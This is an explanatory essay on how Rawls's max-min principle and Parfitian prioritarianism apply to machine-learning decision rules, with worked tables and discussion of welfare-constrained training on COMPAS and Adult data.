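# Rawlsian Max-Min and Prioritarian Principles in Machine-Learning Decision Rules

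## The principles, the decision rules and the idea of an institution

Max-min and prioritarianism are two principles in political philosophy for choosing between distributions of benefits. Under max-min, the best distribution is the one in which the worst-off person or group is as well off as possible. Under prioritarianism, everyone's benefits count, but a benefit of a given size counts for more the worse off its recipient is. The best-known max-min principle comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999, revised from the 1971 edition), and Rawls meant it for the main institutions of a society. Most discussion of prioritarianism goes back to Derek Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995), the text of a 1991 lecture.

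Since the late 2010s, computer scientists and philosophers have applied both principles to machine learning, in which a program fits a statistical model to past cases and people use the model's predictions to decide about new ones. Some turned a principle into the quantity that the program maximises during training. Others argued about whether a principle of justice can govern a rule for granting loans or ranking job seekers at all.

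### Scores, decisions and errors

A classifier is a program that learns from past examples to sort cases into classes. Trained on the records of earlier borrowers, it finds patterns that separate those who repaid from those who did not. It then gives each new applicant a score, usually a number between 0 and 1, that estimates the chance of repayment. To act on the score, the bank needs a decision rule, a function that turns the prediction into a decision, such as lending if the score exceeds 0.8 and refusing otherwise. A second bank that lends above 0.7 can use the same classifier and accept an applicant whom the first bank refuses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes tools that help allocate benefits and burdens, as this one does, from tools that supply information, such as search engines. Most of the debate about fairness has concerned tools that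 allocate.

Such a rule can make two kinds of error. If repayment is the "positive" outcome, a false positive is an applicant the bank expected to repay who defaults, and a false negative is an applicant the bank expected to default who would have repaid. The false positive rate is the share of false positives among all people whose true outcome is negative, and the false negative rate is the share of false negatives among all people whose true outcome is positive. A group's error rate, in the simplest sense, is the share of its members for whom the prediction is wrong.

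Which group is worst off can depend on the measure. Suppose a bank receives loan applications from 100 people in each of two groups. In group A, 80 would repay and the bank refuses 8 of them, while 20 would default and the bank lends to 5 of them. The false negative rate is 10%, the false positive rate is 25% and the error rate is 13%. In group B, 50 would repay and the bank refuses 15 of them, while 50 would default and the bank lends to 5 of them. The false negative rate is 30%, the false positive rate is 10% and the error rate is 20%. Group B is worse off by the error rate, but group A is worse off by the false positive rate. An error also doesn't always hurt the person concerned. A false positive at the bank gives someone a loan they wanted but could not repay, whereas in a bail hearing, where the "positive" outcome is a new crime, a false positive can mean jail for someone who would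 not have committed one.

The bail case made group error rates famous. Many US states and localities use a tool called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. But Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Computer scientists then proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, only a perfect tool can have both equal error rates and equally predictive scores for the two groups. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the resulting literature has "a hole at its very center" because its contributors seldom make clear what they think fairness requires.

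Both sides in the COMPAS dispute compared one group's treatment with another's. Max-min and prioritarian principles start instead from how well each person or group fares. Applying them requires a benefit function, which assigns a number to what a person gains or loses from a given decision and true outcome, such as getting a loan and repaying it, or being refused one they would have repaid. Somebody has to choose those numbers, and that choice can matter as much as the choice of principle.

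### Four rules for three people

Suppose a lender can adopt one of four decision rules, and the numbers below are the resulting benefits to the three people affected. Under a convention of Parfit's, one unit is an equally large benefit whoever gets it, so a person who goes from 9 to 10 gains exactly as much as a person who goes from 1 to 2. The units are not money, because a hundred dollars usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, and the numbers already include that difference.

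| Rule | Benefits | Sum | Sum of square roots | Sum of −b⁻³ | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 9, 10 | 20 | 7.16 | −1.0024 | 1 |
| P | 3, 7, 8 | 18 | 7.21 | −0.0419 | 3 |
| M | 4, 4, 5 | 13 | 6.24 | −0.0393 | 4 |
| E | 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 5.20 | −0.1111 | 3 |

A utilitarian adds up the benefits and chooses U, although one of the three people gets next to nothing. A follower of max-min looks only at the last column and chooses M. Max-min ranks P and E equally because the lowest figure is 3 in both. Leximin follows max-min but breaks ties by comparing the second worst-off, then the third, and so on. It ranks P above E because the second worst-off person has 7 under P and 3 under E.

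Rawls also states leximin, but he expected it to go unused in practice because, when the better-off can gain a great deal, there will surely be some way to help the less fortunate as well. His claim is about whole economies, and nothing guarantees that it holds for a single loan rule. Ties in which only the better-off can gain therefore deserve more attention in machine learning than Rawls gave them.

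Strict equality, the demand that everyone have the same, allows only E. This is odd, since M gives all three people more than E does. Going from M to E is levelling down, which means reaching equality by making some people worse off and nobody better off. A program can do the same if it equalizes two groups' error rates by making more mistakes about the group it used to judge more accurately.

Hardly anyone recommends levelling down. Most people who value equality also value other things, so they can say that M is better than E on balance. Parfit's levelling-down objection still applies to them. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must grant that E is better than M in one respect, and that it would be better in one respect if all the sighted went blind, even if the blind gained nothing. Parfit expected many people to find that impossible to believe. Parfit (2012) later insisted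 that a sensible verdict on balance does not answer the objection, because a moral theory can also be wrong about which facts make an outcome better or worse.

The philosopher Larry Temkin accepts the implication, even in the case of blindness. The objection does not apply to those who oppose inequality only as a wrong that some people do to others, because they never claimed that equality makes an outcome better. Parfit thought the objection had great force but did not settle the matter.

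Sufficiency is the view that people should have enough, and that differences above that threshold do not matter. If 3 units are enough, P, M and E all pass, and sufficiency gives no reason to prefer one of them. If 4 are enough, only M passes. Because the result depends on the threshold, the view is of little use to a lender who cannot justify a particular one.

### The prioritarian formula

Parfit puts the priority view in one sentence: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." In symbols, with b₁ to bₙ for the benefits of n people, a prioritarian ranks options by

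W = w(b₁) + w(b₂) + … + w(bₙ),

where w always rises with b but rises ever more slowly; its graph is concave. A formula of this type, which turns everyone's level of benefit into one number for ranking options, is a social welfare function. The square root is a convenient choice of w. With it, the step from 1 to 2 adds 0.41 to W and the step from 9 to 10 adds only 0.16. By the sum of square roots P comes first in the table, though only just ahead of U. M, which has the highest minimum, comes third.

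Prioritarianism resembles the economic law of diminishing marginal utility, which says that an extra dollar benefits people less the more dollars they already have. In Parfit's version, the benefit itself matters less morally the better off its recipient is. The economic law is a generalisation about people and has exceptions, but the prioritarian weighting is a moral claim, so it holds even when the rich would benefit more from a resource than the poor.

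Parfit left to judgement how much more a benefit to the badly off should count. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, describe the two extremes. Utilitarianism gives the worse off no priority, while leximin gives them absolute priority, so that a tiny benefit to a worse-off person outweighs a huge one to people who are better off.

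The power family spans the range between these ends by varying one exponent. Let w(b) = bᵃ, for positive b. At a = 1 this gives the plain sum, and at a = ½ the sum of square roots. At a = 0 the logarithm replaces the power. Below zero, bᵃ falls as b rises, so the function becomes w(b) = −bᵃ. A lower exponent gives stronger priority to the worse off. Rule P still comes first at a = −2, but at a = −3 rule M overtakes it, with −0.0393 against −0.0419, so the prioritarian formula agrees with max-min at that exponent.

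As the exponent a falls further, the prioritarian rules eventually agree with max-min wherever max-min ranks one option above another. The weight on a small benefit to a person at 3, compared with the same benefit to a person at 4, is (4/3) raised to the power 1 − a. This ratio is 1 for the plain sum and grows without limit as a falls. Eventually a small benefit to the person at 3 outweighs the same benefit to each of any fixed number of people at 4 or above. Equivalently, the power mean ((b₁ᵃ + … + bₙᵃ)/n)^(1/a) approaches the lowest b as a goes to minus infinity. When two options have the same lowest b, the next person up decides, so the limiting ranking is leximin.

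Max-min is a mathematical limit of prioritarian rules, but prioritarians have a different reason for favouring the badly off. The priority they give a person depends on that person's absolute level, whatever anyone else has. Parfit compares this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody stood lower down. With square roots, raising someone from 4 to 5 adds 0.24 to W whether the others are at 3 or at 30. Under max-min, the same improvement is worth nothing if somebody else is at 3, and it is the only thing that counts if all the others are at 30.

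The other difference is whether the number of people who gain matters. If one person falls from 4 to 1, the loss with square roots is exactly 1. Each person who rises from 9 to 10 adds 0.162, so seven such gains outweigh the fall. With w(b) = −b⁻³, the function that agreed with max-min in the table, it takes about 2,650 of them, but a large bank has far more applicants than that. For any fixed w of this kind, some finite number of small gains to the comfortable will justify a heavy loss to one person, whereas under max-min no number will. The main dispute between the two views is over which of these features is more worrying, and it becomes a practical one when a decision rule covers a million people.

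### Rawls's two principles

The max-min rule in the table still differs somewhat from what Rawls proposed. Rawls has two principles. The first gives each person an equal right to a full set of basic liberties, including the vote, free speech, liberty of conscience and freedom from arbitrary arrest. The second requires that social and economic inequalities attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and that they be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. This last requirement is the difference principle. Rawls illustrates it with the gap in life prospects between people who start out among entrepreneurs and those who start out among unskilled workers. The gap is just only if narrowing it would leave the workers even worse off, for instance because the hope of wealth leads entrepreneurs to do things that raise workers' prospects.

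Rawls ranks these demands in strict, or "lexical", order, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters tie. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, a basic liberty can be limited only for the sake of liberty, fair equality of opportunity comes before the difference principle, and the difference principle comes before efficiency and the sum of advantages. Rawls later placed a requirement to meet citizens' basic needs ahead of everything else. The difference principle, which is the part machine-learning researchers usually borrow, is therefore well down the list, and Rawls did not offer it as a rule that could stand alone.

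Rawls argues for the principles by imagining people who choose them together behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own class, talents or idea of a good life. Someone who may turn out to hold any position has a reason to care about the lowest one. The strength of that reason is disputed. Rawls himself named three special conditions for choosing by the worst outcome, and the economist John Harsanyi objected that it is irrational to base a decision entirely on an unlikely disaster.

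Rawls also avoided calling the difference principle "maximin". Economists used that word for a rule of choice under great uncertainty, and Rawls did not want readers to think that his principle of justice rested on an extreme fear of risk. The phrase "Rawlsian max-min", now common in computer science, blurs his distinction between the principle of justice and the rule of choice.

Parfit regarded the difference principle as an extreme kind of prioritarianism. It gives absolute priority to the worst-off group, though Rawls applied it only to the basic structure and combined it with his other principles. This reading can be tested on a choice such as the one between E and P, where some people can gain without making those at the bottom worse off. Parfit found three incompatible answers in Rawls's text: that the equal option is better, that the two are equally good, and that the unequal one is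 better. He took the last to be Rawls's real view, since people behind the veil want as much as they can get for themselves and gain nothing from holding others down.

### Who the least advantaged are

Rawls treats the least advantaged as a group, with a representative member standing for all of them. They have fared worst in three kinds of luck: the family and class they came from, their natural endowments, and what happened to them afterwards. Rawls measures their position in primary goods, which are the things a rational person wants whatever else they want. The main ones are rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. He excludes happiness partly because people with different aims can agree on how to compare incomes and rights, but could hardly do so for the success of their lives.

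Rawls identifies the least advantaged by the bundle of these goods that a person in a given position can expect over a lifetime. A millionaire who is refused a credit card may be the person worst off under the bank's decisions that day, but is nowhere near the least advantaged in Rawls's sense.

Rawls also assumes that everyone's physical needs and mental capacities fall "within the normal range", which leaves questions of health care and mental capacity out of the theory at first. He reasons that justice between full and active participants in society is the first problem, and that harder cases might distract from it. A hospital or an employment office cannot postpone decisions about its disabled clients in this way, even if a philosopher can.

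Rawls admitted that any boundary for the least advantaged group would be somewhat arbitrary. He suggested counting everybody with about the income and wealth of an unskilled worker or less, or everybody below half the median. The choice can change how the rules rank. If the two lower people in the table count together as the least advantaged, U and P tie at 10 units and M has only 8, so M drops from first under max-min to third.

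Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006), in *Who are the least advantaged?*, complain that most writers ignore this and treat the difference principle as leximin. Rawls had described a principle that allows trade-offs within the least advantaged group and gives the group as a whole absolute priority over everyone else. Tungodden and Vallentyne ask which definitions of the group allow such trade-offs without producing cyclic judgements. Suppose that the least advantaged are all those below the average, and that we add up everyone's benefits, ignoring whatever anyone has above the average. The option (1, 2, 12), with an average of 5, then scores 1 + 2 + 5 = 8, and (1, 3, 5), with an average of 3, scores 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, so the first wins. But only the first two people are ever below average. The first has the same in both options and the second has less in the option that wins, so the method fails the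 people it was meant to help.

Tungodden and Vallentyne prove that this problem arises for any cutoff at or below the average or the median. With such a cutoff, a consistent difference principle can never rank one option as more just than another if its single worst-off person has less, at least where that person belongs to the worst-off group in both options. Giving priority to the group therefore becomes very close to giving priority to the worst-off individual.

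Tungodden and Vallentyne do find a way to avoid max-min, which is to set the cutoff a fixed distance above the lowest level. With a distance of 5, the option (1, 5, 10) has a cutoff of 6 and scores 12, while (2, 2, 10) has a cutoff of 7 and scores 11, so the first wins even though its worst-off person has less. But they also think that two options being compared should share one cutoff, and with a shared cutoff the method produces a cycle of three options, each more just than the next. They left open whether another method would avoid this. The usual shortcut from Rawls to plain max-min is therefore less careless than it seems, at least for the most common ways of defining the worst-off group.

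### Institutions and the basic structure

Rawls explicitly intends his principles for institutions, and applying them to machine learning is most open to question on this point. He defines an institution as a public system of rules that defines positions and attaches rights, duties, powers and immunities to them. The rules permit some actions, forbid others and provide for penalties. Parliaments, trials, markets and systems of property are institutions, and so are games and rituals. The rules are public in the sense that everyone who takes part knows what they require and knows that the others know it too. Rawls concedes that actual institutions do not always meet this condition, and treats it as a simplifying assumption.

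The basic structure includes only a society's major institutions, such as the political constitution, competitive markets, private property in the means of production, and the family. Rawls's later essay *The Basic Structure as Subject* describes it as the way in which these institutions "fit together into one system", assign fundamental rights and duties, and shape the division of advantages. Rawls applies the two principles to this system first because its effects are so deep and begin at birth. People born into different positions can expect different lives, and nobody can have deserved a starting place. Influence alone does not make an institution basic. On the reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, religion falls outside the basic structure, even though it has shaped lives as deeply as property law, because a society can sustain cooperation among its members without it.

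Rawls distinguishes a single rule, an institution and the basic structure as a whole, and warns against judging one as though it were another. A just institution can contain an unjust rule, and one apparent injustice may compensate for another. A system can also be unjust because of how its institutions combine, even if each of them is just.

Rawls also says that the principles may not work for the rules of private associations, and that they do not cover someone who shares out goods among particular needy people. When a fixed stock of goods is to be divided among known claimants who did not cooperate to produce it, he finds it natural to go by need, or even to maximise total satisfaction. A bank with a loan budget and a queue of applicants looks much like that case, so the principles may not apply to it directly. But Rawls thought that a sound theory of the basic structure, "with suitable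 modifications", should help with other questions of justice too.

A decision rule might nevertheless resemble an institution. Like a law or a tax schedule, it settles in advance what people of each description will receive, and so distributes benefits and burdens among whole classes of people. When many lenders, employers or public offices rely on the same rule, it can also affect people's prospects over their whole lives. Rawls started with the basic structure because it has this kind of effect.

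## A minimum level of welfare as a constraint on training

If a decision rule distributes benefits as an institution does, people could judge it the way Rawls's parties judge a society, without knowing whose place they will take. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) applied this thought experiment to model training in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*. They ask the engineer to imagine being one of the people affected by the model's decisions, without knowing which one, and to prefer the model that looks best from that position. Training then searches for the most accurate model that gives such a person at least a set amount of expected utility.

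Most earlier definitions of fairness in machine learning required equality in some measure, such as error rates or the share of people who get a loan. Heidari and colleagues objected that equality alone does not distinguish a model that gives everyone a little from one that gives everyone a lot.

### From predictions to utilities

The construction starts from a benefit function b(y, ŷ), where y is the outcome recorded in the data, ŷ is the model's prediction, and higher values are better for the person. People gain when the prediction is higher than the recorded outcome and lose when it is lower. For numerical predictions, Heidari and colleagues use b = ŷ − y + 1, so an exactly correct prediction gives a benefit of 1.

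For a yes-or-no prediction, somebody has to assign a number to each of four cases. In an experiment on the COMPAS data, Heidari and colleagues counted "will not reoffend" as the positive prediction, because defendants want it, and chose the benefits below.

| What the person did | What the model predicted | Benefit | Utility at α = 0.8 | Utility at α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | Would reoffend | 0 | 0 | 0 |
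| Did not reoffend | Would not reoffend | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reoffended | Would reoffend | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reoffended | Would not reoffend | 1.5 | 1.38 | 1.08 |

The utility of a benefit is u(b) = b^α, with α between 0 and 1. Someone behind the veil has the same chance of turning out to be each of the n people in the data, so their expected utility is the plain average

U = (u(b₁) + u(b₂) + … + u(bₙ)) / n.

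In the COMPAS case, α affects only the value of a lenient mistake, because 0 and 1 stay the same when raised to any positive power. A harsh mistake, predicting a new crime from someone who commits none, always lowers welfare by 1 compared with a correct prediction. A lenient mistake adds 0.38 at α = 0.8, so three of them outweigh one harsh mistake, while at α = 0.2 it takes twelve to do so.

### The floor and why a solver can handle it

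Training minimises the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, on the condition that U is at least τ. This sets a minimum for the average but not for each person's benefit, so a model can satisfy the condition while some people get nothing.

The training problem has to include accuracy, because the model with the highest welfare gives everybody the positive prediction. A bank that maximised U would lend to every applicant. The value of τ therefore determines how far the bank must move from its most accurate model towards lending to everyone. Heidari and colleagues say only that one must choose it carefully.

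This formula appeals to engineers because it is convex. In linear regression, the prediction is a weighted sum of a person's features, and training consists of choosing the weights. If two sets of weights both satisfy the floor, their average gives each person the average of the two benefits. Because u is concave, the utility of that average benefit is at least as high as the average of the two utilities, so the averaged weights satisfy the floor too. The permitted weights therefore form one connected region without holes. The squared error is bowl-shaped over that region, so a solver that keeps moving downhill will reach the best permitted model and can't get stuck at a mediocre one.

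Yes-or-no decisions are harder, because the decision jumps as the score crosses the threshold. Heidari and colleagues replaced the decision in the constraint with the score itself, divided by 5. They also fixed the length of the weight vector at 1, since scaling up all the weights could otherwise raise the measured benefit without changing any decision. But vectors of length 1 form the surface of a sphere, and the average of two distinct points on that surface lies inside the sphere. The program for COMPAS, as they wrote it, is therefore not convex, and the guarantee of an exact solution holds only for regression.

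### Which axioms lead to a power

Heidari and colleagues justify b^α with old results in welfare economics, which show that a few conditions on a social welfare function rule out almost every other form. The function must rise when everyone gains (monotonicity), and swapping benefits between people must not change it (symmetry). People whose benefit is the same under two options must not affect how the options compare (independence of unconcerned agents). Together with continuity, these conditions imply that the function ranks options by a sum w(b₁) + … + w(bₙ).

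The ranking must also stay the same if we multiply all benefits by the same number, as when we convert dollars into cents. The importance of a small gain to one person relative to another can then depend only on the ratio of their benefits, and the only smooth functions w with that property are powers and the logarithm. This result is the Debreu–Gorman theorem. Under the Pigou–Dalton principle, moving benefit from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing their positions, is an improvement, which requires an exponent below 1.

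Max-min is not on the list. It violates independence because it makes the value of one person's gain depend on how others fare. Leximin, the limit of the power family, satisfies every axiom except continuity. A Rawlsian who rejects the derivation would therefore have to argue against continuity, which rules out absolute priority for the worse-off. The axioms do not determine the exponent.

### What happened in the experiments

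Heidari and colleagues used two datasets. The COMPAS data covered 5,278 defendants and included features such as age, number of earlier offences and severity of the charge, as well as whether each defendant reoffended within two years. The other dataset described 1,994 American communities by 101 features, and the task was to predict the rate of violent crime.

Heidari and colleagues first trained five classifiers on COMPAS without a welfare floor. The mean benefit was 0.97 for logistic regression, 0.96 for a neural network and for AdaBoost, and 0.89 for a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour model. Ranking the five by welfare at α = 0.8 gave the same order as ranking them by the Atkinson index, which measures inequality as the fraction of the average benefit that people could give up without any loss of welfare if they shared the rest equally. This agreement is unsurprising because Heidari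 and colleagues proved that the two rankings must coincide for models with the same mean benefit, and these means were close.

They then imposed the floor and varied it. Accuracy fell as τ rose, and fell further when α was lower. Inequality between individuals, measured by the Atkinson index, fell steadily as τ rose, and faster when α was low. The gaps between racial groups in false negative and false positive rates also shrank, and on COMPAS they eventually reached zero.

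The gaps vanish on COMPAS only because the model ends up predicting that nobody will reoffend. No group then has any false negatives, and every group has a false positive rate of 100%. The trained weights confirm this. As τ rose, the constant the model adds to everyone's score kept rising, and the weight on being male, which had counted against a defendant, eventually changed sign.

The same thing happens in regression, where the effect can be calculated. Heidari and colleagues proved that if a linear model could fit the data perfectly, the best response to a floor τ above 1 is to add τ^(1/α) − 1 to every prediction. With τ = 1.1 and α = ½, everyone gets an extra 0.21, which leaves the differences between people's predictions unchanged. On the crime data, the average gap between groups' predictions fell at first and then rose again. The floor raised people's benefits, but much of the rise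 came from leniency toward everyone rather than from attention to those at the bottom.

The crime data also fit this idea of individual welfare poorly. The "individuals" are communities, and a high benefit means that the model predicts less crime than there was, which does not clearly help anyone.

### Model A and model D

An example from the paper's opening pages shows what kind of principle the measure is. Four models each give benefits to five people.

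| Model | Benefits | Mean | Average utility at α = ½ | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 for everyone | 0.80 | 0.894 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 | 0.80 | 0.884 | 0.50 |
| C | 1 for everyone | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| D | 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1, 1.3 | 1.00 | 0.996 | 0.78 |

When two models have the same mean, the more equal one ranks higher, so A beats B and C beats D. But D beats A, because four people gain a good deal and the fifth loses only 0.02. Heidari and colleagues consider this the sensible ranking, and most people would probably agree. Max-min instead ranks A above D, because the lowest welfare level is 0.8 under A and 0.78 under D.

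The measure is prioritarian in form because it sums concave functions of people's benefits, but it gives the worst-off only weak priority. With α = ½, the lowest person in D could drop from 0.78 to about 0.14 before A scored higher. With α = 0.8, the value used in the comparison of classifiers, that person could drop to about 0.005. The power family would match max-min's ranking of the original D only if the exponent were lowered to about −64, far outside the 0-to-1 range that Heidari and colleagues consider.

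A negative exponent would hardly have worked on COMPAS, where a harsh mistake has a benefit of 0. With an exponent of zero or less, a single harsh mistake would make the total minus infinity. Max-min across individuals has a similar problem, because all models that make at least one harsh mistake score 0 and tie. Researchers who want max-min in classification usually apply it to the error rates of whole groups.

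### Harsanyi's veil and Rawls's

Heidari and colleagues credit the veil of ignorance to Rawls, but they use it to perform John Harsanyi's calculation. Harsanyi had proposed much the same thought experiment in the 1950s. According to *What is the general Welfare?* (2025), both men wanted to do without an outside planner who weighs one person's interests against another's. Each claimed that everyone behind the veil would agree on a single rule, but they disagreed completely about which rule that would be.

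Harsanyi's chooser has an equal chance of being anyone and maximises expected utility, so they pick the arrangement with the highest average utility. Rawls's parties don't know their chances of ending up in each position and are choosing once, for their whole lives, so Rawls thinks they would protect the lowest position instead of betting on a better one. Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, models the contrast as a game in which one player designs a world and an opponent then decides who the designer will be in it. If the opponent can choose freely, they pick the worst-off person, so the designer does best by following max-min. If the opponent must choose uniformly at random, the designer maximises the average. Giving the opponent partial freedom produces the rules in between, including the power means.

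Harsanyi's objection about unlikely disasters looks strong in the case of A and D, and Rawls would not have chosen by the worst outcome there either. His three conditions for doing so are that the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and could hardly accept some outcomes of the other options. With A and D, each position has a one-in-five chance, the possible gain is as large as 0.5, and 0.78 is about as acceptable as 0.8.

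Bail is a more serious test, because a person who wrongly goes to jail may well find that outcome unacceptable. Yet a court can count from its own records how often this happens, so the first condition, that probabilities are unknown, still seems to fail. A Rawlsian can answer that the veil of ignorance withholds probabilities from the parties to keep their choice impartial, whatever statistics may exist. That answer is consistent, but a designer who accepts it would have to ignore figures in the test data when choosing a decision rule.

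The two rules also need different information. Max-min requires knowing only who is worst off. Harsanyi's average depends on the size of every gain and loss, so it matters whether a lenient mistake is worth 1.5 or 1.2. Engineers usually make such numbers up, which is a reason to prefer max-min that doesn't depend on risk aversion. Critics of both rules have asked how anyone could know that all free and rational people would accept either one.

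The veil of ignorance hides less in machine learning than in either philosopher's version. In *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, Rigobon (2023) observes that people can infer something about themselves merely from being in a dataset, for instance that they are applying for a high-interest loan or have been in prison. Rigobon's training objective has one parameter, which shifts it from the average loss to the highest individual loss. This makes welfare the goal of training, whereas Heidari and colleagues used it as a constraint on maximizing accuracy. Rigobon assumes that Rawls's other principles, on basic liberties and fair opportunity, already hold, but concedes that they may not in actual societies.

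### Aversion to risk and priority for the worse-off

The average of b^α can be interpreted in two ways. In Harsanyi's interpretation, u(b) is the value of a benefit to the person who gets it, and everyone's utility counts equally. The function is concave because people dislike risk and would rather have 0.8 for certain than an even chance of 0.5 or 1.1. In the prioritarian interpretation, b already measures how well off the person is, and the concavity gives more moral weight to benefits for people who are worse off. The formula is the same in both, so nobody could tell from a trained model which one its designer had in mind.

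The risk-based and prioritarian interpretations of α differ in what would justify changing it. Attitudes to risk are facts about people that researchers can study by offering them gambles. If a population turned out to be indifferent to risk, α would be 1 under the risk-based interpretation and badly-off members would lose their extra weight, but a prioritarian would see no reason to change α. Heidari and colleagues also mention that α could differ between people, though they use the same value for everyone. Such variation is natural if α describes attitudes to risk, but it would be bizarre in a moral weighting, because the strength of a poor applicant's claim would depend on that applicant's attitude to risk.

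Heidari and colleagues argue for their measure in terms of risk. Anyone who adopts it to give priority to the worse-off needs a separate argument, and in particular a moral reason for the value of α.

### Fairness constraints that help nobody

In *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification* (2018), Lily Hu and Yiling Chen ask what ordinary training already implies about welfare. They imagine a planner who hands out loans to maximise a weighted sum of utilities, and work out which weights would make the planner reproduce a classifier's decisions. Suppose two applicants have the same score, but a loan would be worth four units of utility to the poorer one and one unit to the richer. The classifier ranks them equally, so a planner who does the same must be weighting the richer applicant's welfare four times as heavily. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025)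 makes the general point that maximising any unweighted average, including accuracy, already involves a position on how to distribute value.

*Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (Hu and Chen, 2019) bears directly on the choice between a welfare floor and the more usual demand for parity between groups. Hu and Chen trained a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes, under a limit ε on how strongly people's distance from the boundary may vary with their group. A smaller ε is a stricter fairness constraint. They defined a group's welfare as the share of its members who get the positive decision, and tracked how each person's decision changed with ε.

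Over some ranges of ε, tightening the constraint moves the decision boundary and lowers the learner's accuracy without changing anyone's decision. A decision changes only when the boundary crosses a person. Sometimes that person loses the loan and nobody else gets one, so one group is worse off, the other is no better off, and the lender's predictions are less accurate. Several such changes can leave both groups worse off. Always preferring the stricter constraint therefore violates the Pareto principle, which says that an option everybody prefers is the better one. On the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, the welfare of men and women rose and fell irregularly as ε shrank from about 0.175, where the constraint starts to have an effect. At some stricter settings, both groups did worse than at a looser one.

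The theorem requires only one such step, so it shows that parity constraints can produce levelling down in practice, not that they usually do harm. A welfare floor can't do this in the same way, because making some people worse off and nobody better off always lowers U, which never helps satisfy the floor. Raising τ may still hurt particular people if the gains to others are large enough.

### Losses, small groups and how much data it takes

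Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, questioned the step from loss to benefit. Most training programs minimise a loss, and there is no neutral way to convert it into a positive benefit. One has to subtract the loss from some constant, and the choice of constant can change which rule ranks higher. In the three-person table in the previous section, rule P (3, 7, 8) narrowly beat rule U (1, 9, 10) by the sum of square roots. If all three people get one extra unit under both rules, U wins by 7.89 to 7.83. Cousins proved that every power mean approaches the plain average as the constant grows. The "+ 1" in ŷ − y + 1 therefore affects how much priority the worse-off get. The scale axiom doesn't prevent this, because it concerns only multiplication. Max-min is unaffected, because adding the same amount to everyone can't change who is lowest.

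Cousins's remedy is to aggregate the losses directly into a measure of overall harm, which he calls malfare. Nearly the same axioms again lead to the power mean, now with an exponent p of at least 1. At p = 1 malfare is the average loss, and as p grows it approaches the loss of the worst-off group. Cousins trained classifiers on the Adult data with five racial groups, raising p from 1 to 32. At p = 1 the model performed poorly on small groups, as expected, since 85% of the people are white. As p rose, results improved first for the Black group (9.6% of the data) and later, sharply, for the Native American group (just under 1%). The losses of the white and Asian groups generally increased.

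Part of the improvement did not carry over to new data. The smallest groups had only about 400 members, and the model partly memorised them, so it looked fairer in training than it was. The problem worsened as p rose, because a high p makes the result depend on the groups with the least data. Any rule that favours the worst-off has the same problem when the worst-off groups are small.

Welfare can be even harder to estimate than malfare. Suppose welfare is the geometric mean of utilities (the power mean with exponent 0), and one group makes up 1% of the population. Everyone else has a utility of 1, while the small group's utility is its success rate, 1 in 10,000. Welfare is then 0.0001 to the power 0.01, or about 0.91. If the small group never succeeds, welfare is 0. Even at the higher success rate, a sample of 1,000 people from the group will contain no success about 90% of the time, so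 a sample of that size usually can't be used to distinguish 0.91 from 0. Cousins (2023), in *Revisiting Fair-PAC Learning and the Axioms of Cardinal Welfare*, found that this difficulty is severe only when the exponent is close to 0 or some group is very small. Otherwise, learning a welfare-maximising model takes more data than minimising malfare, but not exponentially more.

The same paper adds optional axioms that narrow down the exponent. One requires every gain to count, even while somebody else is at zero, which is possible only if the exponent is above 0. Another requires welfare to fall to zero as any group's utility does, which is possible only if the exponent is 0 or less, so the two axioms are incompatible. Heidari and colleagues set α between 0 and 1, which satisfies the first axiom. Under their measure, leaving a person with nothing is therefore a limited loss that enough gains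 elsewhere can outweigh.

Later papers use this family or a similar one for problems other than classification. *Optimal Voting* (2026) uses power means to evaluate voting rules. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) uses a one-parameter family that also ranges from utilitarian to max-min to study when a generative AI tool should ask its user a question.

### When the label is unjust

The weakest part of the 2018 construction is the benefit function. Heidari and colleagues describe y as a person's "true/deserved outcome", but in the data it is only the recorded outcome. Suppose two people do the same work, and their employer has paid one of them 0.5 and the other 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that reproduces these salaries gives both a benefit of exactly 1. A model that assigns 0.45 to each gives benefits of 0.95 and 1.05. The total benefit is the same but is now unequally distributed, so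 for every α between 0 and 1 the measure ranks the old, unfair salaries above the equal ones.

Criminal records raise the same problem. If the police make more arrests in one neighbourhood than in another for the same conduct, more residents of the first will have reoffending on record. The model can then correctly predict these records, and each resident whose record it predicts counts as receiving the full benefit of 1. If all predictions are correct, a group whose members all go to jail has the same average utility as a group whose members all go free.

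Parfit's priority view gives weight to people who are badly off in absolute terms. Heidari and colleagues assign low benefits to people who receive a worse decision than their label warrants, so a rich applicant whom the bank wrongly refuses ranks below a destitute one whom it rightly refuses. They also require that a mistaken acceptance be worth more to its recipient than a correct one. A borrower who will default on a loan then counts as better off than one who will repay it, although default can ruin a person.

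These faults lie more in the chosen benefits than in the mathematics. The method allows the benefit function to use other information about a person, such as income, as long as the function stays linear in the prediction. In 2019 Heidari and other co-authors used theories of equality of opportunity to ask what a person deserves. Hu and Chen avoid the label by counting positive decisions, but this treats every loan as good for the borrower.

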